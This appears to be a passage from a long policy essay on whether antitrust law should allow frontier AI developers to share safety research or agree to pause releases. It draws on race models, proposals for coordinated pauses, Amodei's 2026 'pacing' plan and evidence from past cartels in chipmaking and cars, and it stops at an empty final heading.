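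Publication also weakens the argument for a safe harbour. If companies already publish most of the findings that would help their rivals, letting them exchange findings privately adds little. The gain would come mainly from unpublished work, including findings that would help attackers and techniques that reveal how a company trains its models.

Spillovers are lower for those secret techniques, and some of the techniques also make models more useful to customers. If one developer finds a way to make its model refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones, it can win business from the others. The 1988 model predicts that developers who set their budgets together may do less of this kind of work than they would as rivals.

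The model also holds the spillover fixed, but exchanging results is meant to increase it. Suppose a new test costs 10 to develop and is worth 8 to each of two developers. Neither will pay for it alone, but both gain if they pay 5 each. If they promise to share results without agreeing who will pay, each may wait for the other, and neither develops the test. Exchanging findings could therefore encourage free-riding, while a joint project with agreed contributions would reduce it.

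Companies can also free-ride on one another's releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experience. Sharing accident reports would make waiting more informative, which might slow some developers down. But in their model firms can also race to the bottom, deploying too early to gain an advantage, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. If joint research led every developer to the same methods, it could make such a race more likely.

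### Checking, common tests and safety as a selling point

Most of these models reduce safety research to a few numbers, such as the cost of a test or the speed of progress. Working together may also change what developers know about one another and how they compete.

Rivals can check one another's work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each had the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. A developer that expects a competitor to examine its model has more to lose by skipping its own tests. In a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one anonymous respondent suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company, police one another through it, and use it to set minimum standards. A company that had to help pay for its rivals' accidents would take an interest in their testing, but nobody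 has tried this.

Common tests could also show customers, insurers and regulators which developers do worst, if every company ran the tests and published the results. That would make Zuckerberg's claim that buyers will punish unsafe products more realistic, at least for the faults that the tests measure.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a developer with no published result loses 20 in sales because customers assume the worst. At the original testing cost of 10, it still skips the tests, because it gains 40 by skipping them and expects to lose 35. If shared research cuts the testing cost to 2, it would gain only 32 by skipping the tests, so it runs them. Cheaper testing can therefore change the decision if a developer already has another reason to test.

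Companies may respond to published scores by training their models to pass the test without making them safer. If all companies use the same test, a danger it misses could also be present in every major model.

The models lead to different conclusions about whether rivals should know more about one another. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, information increases the danger because teams take greater risks when they can see how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built until they deploy it, because one company can then build a large lead before its rival notices and responds.

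The two results differ because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once, so information can only affect how desperate they are. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other, so the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and react to one another's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. But a company could also learn from a shared test of unreleased models that it is falling behind, and Armstrong's analysis may describe its reaction quite well.

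Finally, sharing could stop developers from competing on safety. A company with better safeguards can now advertise them to hospitals, banks and other cautious customers. If it must give them to its rivals, it loses part of the reward for developing them. Joint research could then raise the industry's minimum standard while reducing anyone's reason to exceed it. This could happen even if developers never agreed to hold safety back, as European carmakers did with emissions technology. Customers could still reward a developer for using the shared methods more carefully than others, if they can tell the difference.

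### What researchers have observed

The conclusions of the worked examples and race models follow from assumptions about what companies want and know. Observations are scarce, and most come from other industries or from experiments.

The best-known example of risk compensation comes from driving. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers had largely offset safety improvements by driving more dangerously. The effect seems to be especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where going slightly faster can decide who wins. Frontier AI may be more like motor racing than ordinary driving in this respect. But a racing driver mainly endangers himself and people nearby, while much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on people far from the company.

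*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment, in which participants played a short race where unsafe development carried a risk to themselves. Falling behind led to unsafe choices. The analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to testing for this result before they saw the data, so it needs repeating. The experiment also didn't include harm to other people or any shared safety research.

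If the result holds for companies, sharing could keep weaker developers from falling so far behind that they become reckless. In Armstrong's model, sharing could instead increase risk, because a smaller lead makes the leading team less careful. Both could be true, since the experiment is about the follower and the model's disaster risk depends on the winner.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. The joint evaluation of 2025 provides no evidence on this point, because it tested models that were already public, so it could not have delayed their release.

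It would be better to compare the length and thoroughness of developers' pre-release testing before and after a shared tool makes one of the tests faster. Suppose the tool saves three weeks. A developer that spends those weeks on tests it used to skip has become more careful. One that instead releases its model three weeks earlier is as careful as before. If it also drops other tests because the new one seems reassuring, the shared research has encouraged it to cut corners.

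## Agreements to delay releases, which a research-only harbour leaves out

Shared research changes how long safety work takes and what it costs, but developers still compete to be first. An agreement to delay releases reduces the value of being first. In the worked example above, a developer skipped its tests mainly because a lead over its rivals was worth $30 million. If every rival waits as long as the developer does, skipping the tests gains it no lead. It saves only the $10 million the tests cost and expects to lose $15 million from accidents, so it runs them. It would run them even in the table's last row, where it had skipped them again because models were safer, since skipping would save $2 million against an expected loss of $5 million.

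But the same agreement limits output, so a court might treat it as per se illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

### A pause triggered by failed tests

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

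The same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in which nothing stops until a model fails a test. As Felstead sets it out in his longer paper, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
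3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

This restricts output less than a fixed moratorium does, and it ties each pause to a particular danger. But if "similar" model is read broadly, a pause could stop a rival's product that has never failed a test. The ban on publishing related research presumably aims to keep others from reproducing the dangerous capability, but it could also hold back findings that would help them guard against it.

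### How the legal risk rises with commitment

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves.

In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure but without promising anyone anything. This raises little antitrust concern because the developers have made no agreement. But a developer that pauses without assurance that its rivals will do the same may fall behind them.

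A version with a common auditor is riskier. Each developer signs its own contract with the same outside body, which tests all their models. Each promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's has failed. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct contract, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. But the second promise means that one company's failed test reduces another company's output. Separate contracts may not help much, because courts can infer a conspiracy when rivals each sign matching terms with one intermediary, knowing that the others will too.

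The riskiest version is a formal agreement in which developers promise each other that they will commission tests, report failures and pause. Felstead thinks a court might well treat that as per se illegal. The fourth version replaces the agreement with a legal requirement, which avoids the antitrust problem.

OpenAI's Assist Clause shows how easily a company can move from a decision of its own to an agreement. A promise only to stop competing with a project close to artificial general intelligence would probably be unilateral. But OpenAI also promised to assist the project and to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", so the other company would have to consent. Felstead thinks the clause could become an illegal agreement to restrict output if OpenAI ever used it, though the charter is too vague to tell when that would be.

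Developers might try to avoid the per se rule through two exceptions that the Supreme Court recognised in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). A court may decline to apply the rule to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or in an industry where rivals must agree on some things to have a product at all. Football teams, for example, must agree on the size of the field. Developers could plausibly rely on the first exception, because no court has ruled on an AI pause. The second fits poorly, because companies already sell frontier models without pausing together. Developers could also avoid the per se rule and still lose. In *NCAA*, the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football and found them unlawful.

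### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

If all the developers in the worked example promised to wait and run their tests, one that secretly broke the promise would gain the $30 million lead and save $10 million in testing, but add $15 million to its expected accident loss. Its net gain would be $25 million. To deter it, the others would need a penalty of more than $25 million, or more than $50 million if they expected to catch only half of all breaches.

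A lasting pause therefore needs written commitments, notice of failed tests, a way to check compliance, and consequences for cheating. Anthropic's research institute similarly wrote, in an essay that Felstead discusses, that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that each laboratory must be able to verify that the others have stopped.

All of this would help a plaintiff. A written commitment establishes an agreement, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Notices of failed tests show that rivals exchanged information about unreleased products, and inspection reports show that they checked whether the others were keeping the bargain. A penalty clause suggests that no participant felt free to compete. Price-fixing cartels use similar arrangements because their members, too, would gain by cheating. If the developers leave these features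 out, the agreement is harder to prove but less likely to hold.

The consumers who sued four AI companies in September have no such documents, as far as anyone knows. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they date the coordination to a statement leading laboratories signed in July, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the complaint places most of it on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly endorsed the essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The plaintiffs have to persuade a court that these endorsements amounted to a commitment, which they would not have to do if the companies had signed a formal agreement to pause.

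### Why safety may fail as a defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The society's code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices.

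The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that judges could not exempt an industry on the ground that competition might do harm there. An industry that wants different treatment has to ask Congress. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also injure people when they are badly made, and the Court did not think judges should respond by protecting their makers from competition.

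The same reasoning would apply to developers who blamed competition for hasty releases. A contributor to the US Chamber of Commerce's panel added that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against lost competition. They also feared that if safety could excuse an anticompetitive agreement, companies would soon cite other social goals to justify such agreements.

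A good cause is not a defence when the per se rule applies. Holland & Knight cite *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), which arose when lawyers for poor defendants in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. Better pay might have improved the defence their clients received, but the Supreme Court still held the boycott per se illegal.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause because an AI catastrophe could be enormous and most of the victims would have had no dealings with the developer. But most people hurt by a collapsing bridge have had no dealings with its engineer either, so the difference seems to be mainly one of scale. It is hard to predict how much weight a judge would give it.

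### Whether preventing a catastrophe increases output

According to Clubic, David Lawrence argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. If courts accepted this, they would not have to choose safety over competition. The argument depends on the period over which one measures output. Suppose that a six-month delay costs customers $10 billion, while a catastrophe that closed the market for years would cost them $500 billion. The delay then saves customers more than it costs them, on average, if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. The rule of reason allows a court to count this benefit because it goes to customers in the same market.

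The developers would have to prove those two percentage points with no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate them. They would also have to explain why a catastrophe was likely. If they said that competition was making them careless, they would be repeating the engineers' argument. And if the court considered the agreement per se illegal, it would not hear the estimate.

Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a restriction on competition can be lawful if it is secondary to a legitimate joint project, reasonably necessary for it, and proportionate to it. For example, two developers might test each other's unreleased models, each promising not to use what it learns in its own products. Neither would hand over a model without that promise, so the restriction should qualify.

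Suppose the two developers also agree that neither will release its model until the three-week test ends. The restriction is short and connected to the project, but the testers could finish their work after a release. The developers might argue that an early release would expose the public to a flaw the testers had just found. A judge might accept that argument, or rule that each developer could have decided to delay on its own.

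A six-month slowdown to let safety research catch up is much harder to defend in this way, because the delay is the purpose of the agreement and serves no other project. Clubic's account of the doctrine makes the same distinction. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is in between, because joint testing is a genuine project but can go ahead without any rival holding back its own model.

The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to view a promise among companies to slow development together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A research-only safe harbour would protect the promise to invest in research and leave the promise to slow development to existing law.

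### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

According to The Indian Express, Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm that they are safe. He did not ask for development to stop, and in his second essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Zvi reviews that essay at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

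His plan has three steps. First, the outside evaluators would get ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could report incidents and examine how a developer trains its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of such agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

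The second step is the one that raises antitrust problems. Holland & Knight explain that it could consist of checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to meet specified safety requirements before developing it further or releasing it. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used for training, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint resembles a safety standard and restricts only models that show a dangerous ability. A cap on computing power is closer to a production quota, because it would apply even if every model had passed every test.

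Such limits would also be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped missile numbers. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might get round limits on inputs. Evaluators inside the companies would see more than a satellite, which is one reason he puts them first.

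Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, expected research to continue at its usual speed and thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would deprive customers of better models while developers kept using them to build the next ones, which is the process that worries Amodei most. Such an agreement would carry much of the legal risk of a slowdown but might bring little of the safety benefit.

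Neither the narrow waiver Amodei requested nor the government mediation he suggested would necessarily be enough. A waiver for conversations would protect the companies' meeting, but not the limits they agreed on there. Mediation alone gives no immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

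### Slowing down without an agreement between rivals

Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified danger threshold. It would bind even companies that refused to sign an agreement, and the government would impose the penalties, which make a pause look like a cartel when companies impose them on each other. Developers could even lobby for such a law together, because courts generally hold that the Sherman Act does not cover joint petitioning of the government. The consumers suing the four companies say they do not object to it.

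Amodei made a similar argument before his September essays, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would instead make the largest developers hire licensed private assessors and would allow emergency restrictions where a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

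The drawback of a statutory duty to stop is the time it would take. Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term, and a badly written duty could fail to cover the danger. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, points out that the EU's AI Act already requires testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models but generally does not cover internal research models before they reach the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model.

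A common government testing period, such as the 30 days that the recent executive order requests, is more modest. If every developer accepts independently, none gains a month by skipping the tests, and rivals don't have to make an agreement with each other. But any developer may decline, and the testing period doesn't shrink a leader's two-month head start. Developers can also keep using a model internally while officials test it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government review of the most advanced models to be mandatory, which would at least prevent developers from opting out.

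Each developer can also make its own commitment to an independent evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Holland & Knight note that this requires no coordination between competitors. The legal risk should stay low as long as each company's obligations depend only on its own models, unlike those under Alaga and Schuett's common auditor. But a developer that waits still loses its lead, so this relieves less time pressure than a mutual delay would.

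It is also unclear how much these evaluators can achieve. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Zvi finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their own intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture might hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing that contract.

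### What leaving delay out would cost

A research-only safe harbour could still protect much of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, including common tests, warnings that a model has failed, and joint work on a remedy. Each developer would then decide alone whether to pause, as in the voluntary version, but with better information. This might work when the danger is obvious and threatens the developer itself. It would probably fail when each developer expects the others to carry on, which is when an agreement would be most useful.

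Companies would also still need some legal caution when discussing the research. A scientist who warns a rival about a failed test will want to know whether the rival still plans to release its model next month, and company lawyers would have to stop the conversation there. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds a similar gap in the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

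In return, customers would stay protected from the kind of agreement most likely to harm them. A company that has just released the best model would profit from six months without a better rival, whatever the state of safety research. If the safe harbour covered delay, as the bill before Congress does, a court would have to work out whether a pause was meant to prevent a disaster or to extend that company's lead. A research-only safe harbour would exclude any agreement on release dates, regardless of motive.

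The loss is also limited because a private pause would bind only the companies that joined. Meta did not endorse the September call for a slowdown, and Chinese developers would have no reason to follow an American agreement. A government order could at least cover every developer in the United States. But if an emergency came before Congress had authorized anyone to issue such an order, developers that wanted to stop together would have to risk treble damages, or stop separately and hope the others did the same.

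## Whether joint research leads to collusion

Companies that met to do research under a safe harbour could still make illegal agreements in private, and the safe harbour would give them a respectable reason to meet.

Developers could collude on price, for example by agreeing what to charge for a model's output. They could agree to divide customers among themselves or to refuse the same ones. They could also collude on safety, by agreeing how much testing or protection each will provide and that nobody will provide more. In tacit collusion, each company keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, so there is no agreement for a court to condemn.

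Economists have mostly studied collusion on price. The best evidence about collusion on safety comes from two legal cases in which carmakers worked together on pollution controls.

### How research partners could come to collude

The simplest way joint research can lead to collusion is through regular contact. People who have worked together for a year know whom they can trust with an improper suggestion, and their meetings don't raise suspicion. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* gives the example of Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida, which pleaded guilty to fixing the price of DRAM chips, partly at joint meetings, and paid more than $732 million in fines. They had been partners in various research ventures. One of these, Sematech, also included Micron, which took part in the price-fixing but escaped criminal fines by informing on the others. But joint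 research was common among chipmakers, so the overlap doesn't prove that the research led to the price-fixing.

Research partners also learn things about each other that help them set prices. A developer that shares an unreleased model for joint testing in February reveals that it probably plans a spring release. A rival that expects no better model before then can put off a price cut. Partners who split the cost of testing may disclose what they pay for computing power, so each can estimate how far the other could cut its prices.

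Shared technology can bring the partners' costs closer together, which makes it easier for them to agree on a price. Suppose no customer would pay more than $20 for a unit of service and demand falls steadily as the price rises. A company with costs of $4 a unit would want a cartel price of $12, while one with costs of $8 would want $14. If joint research reduces both companies' costs to $4, both would want $12.

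Royalties can raise prices even if nobody discusses prices. Suppose two developers jointly own a testing body. Each pays it $2 for every unit it sells, and the body returns its income to them in equal shares. When one developer wins a sale from the other, it pays $2 more and the other pays $2 less, so the body's income and each developer's share of it stay the same. Winning the sale therefore costs the developer $2. Both developers face this charge, so both raise their prices. A flat annual fee would not have this effect.

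A research venture can also give a cartel a way to punish members that cheat. Members are always tempted to cheat, because a company that undercuts the agreed price takes customers from the others until they respond. If cheating would earn a developer $50 million and the price war that followed would cost it $40 million, it would cheat. If the others would also expel it from a research venture worth $20 million to it, cheating would cost $60 million, and it would keep to the agreed price. The threat of expulsion is stronger when the research is more useful, but less convincing if the remaining members would badly miss the expelled company's findings.

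Some experimental evidence supports the importance of expulsion. *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which sellers could legally buy their supplies as a group. This led them to collude tacitly on the prices they charged, but only if the group could exclude members who had broken an earlier bargain.

Not all theorists expect joint research to help a cartel. Partners who develop a product together may end up with versions so alike that a small price cut would win many customers from the others, which makes cheating on the cartel more tempting. Sovinsky also cites a model in which limits on research ventures do little to prevent tacit collusion, because companies can share technology in other ways, such as licensing.

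### Market shares after joint research

Companies that wanted protection under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 had to register their ventures, which has allowed economists to test whether joint research leads to collusion. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) examined how the market shares of participating companies changed.

The reasoning depends on how companies outside the collaboration respond. Take three identical companies with costs of 10 a unit, each selling 22.5 units at a price of 32.5. If two of them secretly act as one, they cut their combined sales from 45 units to 30 to raise the price. The third company responds by raising its sales to 30. The price settles at 40, and the colluders' combined market share falls from 67% to 50%. Joint research that only reduced the partners' costs would instead lead them to sell more and gain market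 share. A fall in the partners' share is therefore a sign of collusion.

In this example the colluders' combined profit also falls, from 1,012.5 to 900, because the outsider benefits so much from the higher price. A small group of partners may therefore have little reason to collude, and Duso and his co-authors expected the danger of collusion to grow with the partners' share of the industry.

In their working paper, Duso and colleagues (2010) started from 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. They matched 1,013 of the participating companies to financial records and compared them with companies in the same industries that had joined no venture. The sample averaged about 430 participants and 5,400 outsiders a year. The table gives the estimated change in a participant's market share over three years. A company's network is the proportion of its direct competitors that it meets across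 all its ventures.

| Participation | Change in market share (percentage points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | No |
| Ventures without direct competitors | +3.4 | Yes |
| Ventures with direct competitors | −0.2 | No |
| Small network (about 2% of competitors) | +0.4 | No |
| Medium network (about 9%) | −0.9 | Weakly |
| Large network (about 39%) | −2.8 | Yes |

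Joint research between companies that don't compete appears to make them more efficient. The working paper marks the 3.4-point gain as significant at the 5% level, but the standard error printed beside it suggests a weaker result. Research with a few competitors seems harmless on average. A loss of 2.8 points is substantial for companies in large networks, which held about 16% of their markets.

The estimated danger point is a network that includes more than 18% of a company's direct competitors. Of the 678 companies that had taken part in a venture with a competitor, 198 exceeded that level at some time, many of them by joining several ventures. In 1999 Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors across its ventures, but never more than 5 in any one of them. An official who examined each venture separately could therefore have missed the danger.

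These results depend on inferring the cause of a change in market share. A company that is already losing customers might join research ventures to catch up. Duso and colleagues tried to correct for this by using companies' size and past patents to predict who would join, which works only if size and past patents had no other effect on market share. They also considered whether large groups work badly together, but large networks of companies that didn't compete gained market share, which counts against that explanation.

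Other weaknesses are harder to repair. The median industry in the data contained 34 companies, many of which probably didn't compete closely. The 18% figure is significant only at the 10% level. The method can't identify what the companies colluded on, since partners that agreed to improve their products more slowly would lose market share too. It also works only if some companies stay outside the cartel, because market shares might not change if every company in the industry joined.

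### Whether companies joined for the research

Eric Helland and Michelle Sovinsky thought that antitrust law's treatment of informers might partly explain why companies registered far fewer joint ventures after 1995.

The Justice Department had offered leniency to companies that confessed to a cartel since 1978, but few came forward. In 1993 it guaranteed immunity from prosecution to the first company that confessed before an investigation began. It also made immunity possible once an investigation was under way, and protected the company's directors and staff. In 1994 it extended a similar offer to individuals who confessed on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

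The new policy made collusion riskier, because any member of a cartel could now escape punishment by reporting the others, but it did not make joint research less useful. Fewer companies should therefore have joined research ventures after the change if some had been joining partly to collude, and there should have been no effect if they all joined only for the research.

Sovinsky published the final version alone in 2022. Using ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, she estimates that the policy reduced the average probability of joining one by 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. The estimates depend heavily on how one defines the market, and range from 21% to 90% for computers and semiconductors. In a 2019 version, Sovinsky and Helland reported an average fall of 30%. Joining was also rare, occurring in only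 about 1% of the observations for computer companies, so even a large percentage fall involves few decisions.

In 1993 Congress extended the 1984 Act to joint production. That should have encouraged companies to register more ventures, so it can't explain the fall. Sovinsky also found that the leniency policy had no significant effect on research spending or patents, as one would expect if it affected only collusion. But she acknowledges that other changes in these industries in the mid-1990s could account for part of her result, namely the internet boom, the arrival of smartphones and the reorganisation of the American telephone business.

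The fall also has an innocent explanation. Once any participant or employee could gain by reporting a cartel, honest companies may have worried that someone would describe an ordinary research meeting as a conspiracy. In that case the policy frightened companies away from legitimate research, which is what supporters of a safe harbour say antitrust law does. Sovinsky's data record who joined, so it is hard to tell from them whether a company that stayed away was guilty or just nervous.

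### Research contracts and prices in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows every cost and sees every price. Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, had 114 students at Tilburg University act as companies in anonymous pairs that stayed together for 35 rounds. The players set a price every round, and every five rounds they decided how much to invest in research to reduce their production costs. Some pairs could sign a binding contract that fixed their research spending, but no pair could discuss or agree on prices.

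Suetens measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the price competing companies would charge and 1 is the price that would maximise their joint profit. She ran the experiment with research that benefited only the company that paid for it, and with research that benefited both companies equally.

| | Research benefits only the payer | Research benefits both |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that could not sign contracts | 0.21 | 0.20 |
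| Pairs that could, in rounds without one | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Pairs that could, in rounds with one | 0.49 | 0.41 |

If the competitive price were 90 and the most profitable joint price 140, a score of 0.49 would mean a price of about 114, compared with about 100 for a score of 0.21. The effect did not fade as the players gained experience.

Research contracts may not explain all of this, because players who are inclined to cooperate will tend both to sign them and to keep their prices high. Suetens partly addressed this problem by comparing rounds with and without a contract for the 20 pairs that had both. These pairs colluded more while they had a contract, though they may have signed when they were already getting on well.

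When research benefited both players, pairs that could sign contracts charged 93.5 on average, the same as pairs that could not. But the pairs that could sign contracts had invested much more in research, which reduced their average production cost from about 29 to about 15. In Suetens's model, competing companies would have passed on about 10 of that saving to customers, but these pairs kept it. A cartel that forms during a successful research project may therefore leave prices unchanged, so customers would see no price rise to complain about.

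Hinloopen and colleagues let players make binding price agreements in one market and watched what they charged in another, where they could make none. When two sellers met only once, the agreements raised the proportion of prices above the competitive level in the second market from 40% to 63%. With three sellers there was no overall effect. The effect also disappeared with two sellers who met repeatedly, perhaps because such pairs can learn to collude without help. Nor did it appear when the first agreement was not binding, or when a player faced someone new in the second market.

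The two studies of real ventures and Suetens's experiment all suggest that joint research can help companies collude on price. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it likely that this sometimes happens, but it does not show that it usually does. The results for small networks and for three sellers suggest that the effect depends a great deal on who takes part and what they commit to.

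### The American carmakers and smog

An agreement to do less about safety might not raise prices, but Roger Alford has warned, according to Clubic, that it could count as manipulating quality. His warning depends on the idea that companies compete on quality as well as price. If companies agree not to improve a product, customers who pay the old price for it lose something, much as they would if they paid more for the same product.

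American carmakers faced an accusation of this kind over smog. In the early 1950s scientists in Los Angeles traced much of the city's smog to car exhaust. In 1953 the carmakers began to study the problem together through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. The agreement looked like a public service because it spared carmakers from reinventing each other's devices and stopped any of them from keeping a useful one to itself.

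In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under the Sherman Act. It alleged that the companies had agreed to eliminate all competition in developing and installing pollution controls, including by promising to install new devices only on a date they had all accepted and by restricting competition for outside inventors' patents. The department did not object to joint research as such.

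One example in the complaint concerned a simple device that returns gases leaking from the engine's crankcase to the cylinders, where they burn. The companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but they allegedly agreed to wait until 1963. The complaint also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models.

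California's law helps explain why the carmakers might have wanted to act together. Few drivers would pay extra for an exhaust-control device that mainly benefited other people, so a carmaker had little to gain from customers by installing one. But the state would make exhaust controls compulsory once it certified at least two workable devices. A carmaker that proved a device practical could therefore raise costs for the whole industry, including itself. In June 1964 the state certified four devices developed by independent manufacturers. The carmakers then found that they could meet the requirement on their 1966 models after all.

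The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement, a court order known as a consent decree, imposed no fine. It prohibited the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about those controls. It also restricted the joint statements they could make to regulators and required them to license the patents they had shared, royalty-free, to anyone who asked.

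Cities and states objected that a settlement would leave them without a judgment to use in their own suits. Private claimants had another difficulty, because a federal appeals court held in 1973 that farmers who blamed smog for damaging their crops could not recover antitrust damages. The court reasoned that their losses fell outside the part of the economy in which the alleged conspiracy had restrained competition. People who breathed the air had perhaps suffered most from the delay, but antitrust damages are not meant to compensate them either.

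The case is weaker evidence than a proven violation would be, and the carmakers could argue that a common programme gave each of them access to technology it lacked. Still, a company has no reason to develop technology quickly if it must share every advance and wait for its rivals before using it.

### The German carmakers and diesel exhaust

The European case provides firmer evidence, because the companies admitted what they had done. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. The system injects a urea solution called AdBlue, which helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Within limits, using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but the tank takes up space and drivers dislike refilling it.

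Much of the companies' cooperation was lawful. The European Commission did not object to them standardising the filler neck so that one nozzle would fit every car, discussing quality standards for AdBlue, or jointly developing a software platform to control the dose. These projects saved money or made the technology easier to use, and left each company free to decide how thoroughly its own cars would clean their exhaust.

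The companies broke the law by agreeing on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and the average amount of AdBlue they expected a car to use. Each then knew that its rivals would not offer much cleaner cars. The Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. They could follow the agreement without breaking any emissions rule, and the Commission did not treat the case as one about the illegal software in Volkswagen's separate diesel scandal.

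In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have been fined about €727 million, but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three settled. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, with no price-fixing or division of customers, so it reduced the fines by a fifth.

The lawful and unlawful parts of the discussions differed little in engineering terms. Engineers discussing how to inject AdBlue accurately would naturally go on to ask how much a car will need, and then how large the tank should be. Those at the meetings may have thought they were still solving a technical problem.

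### How far this carries over to frontier AI

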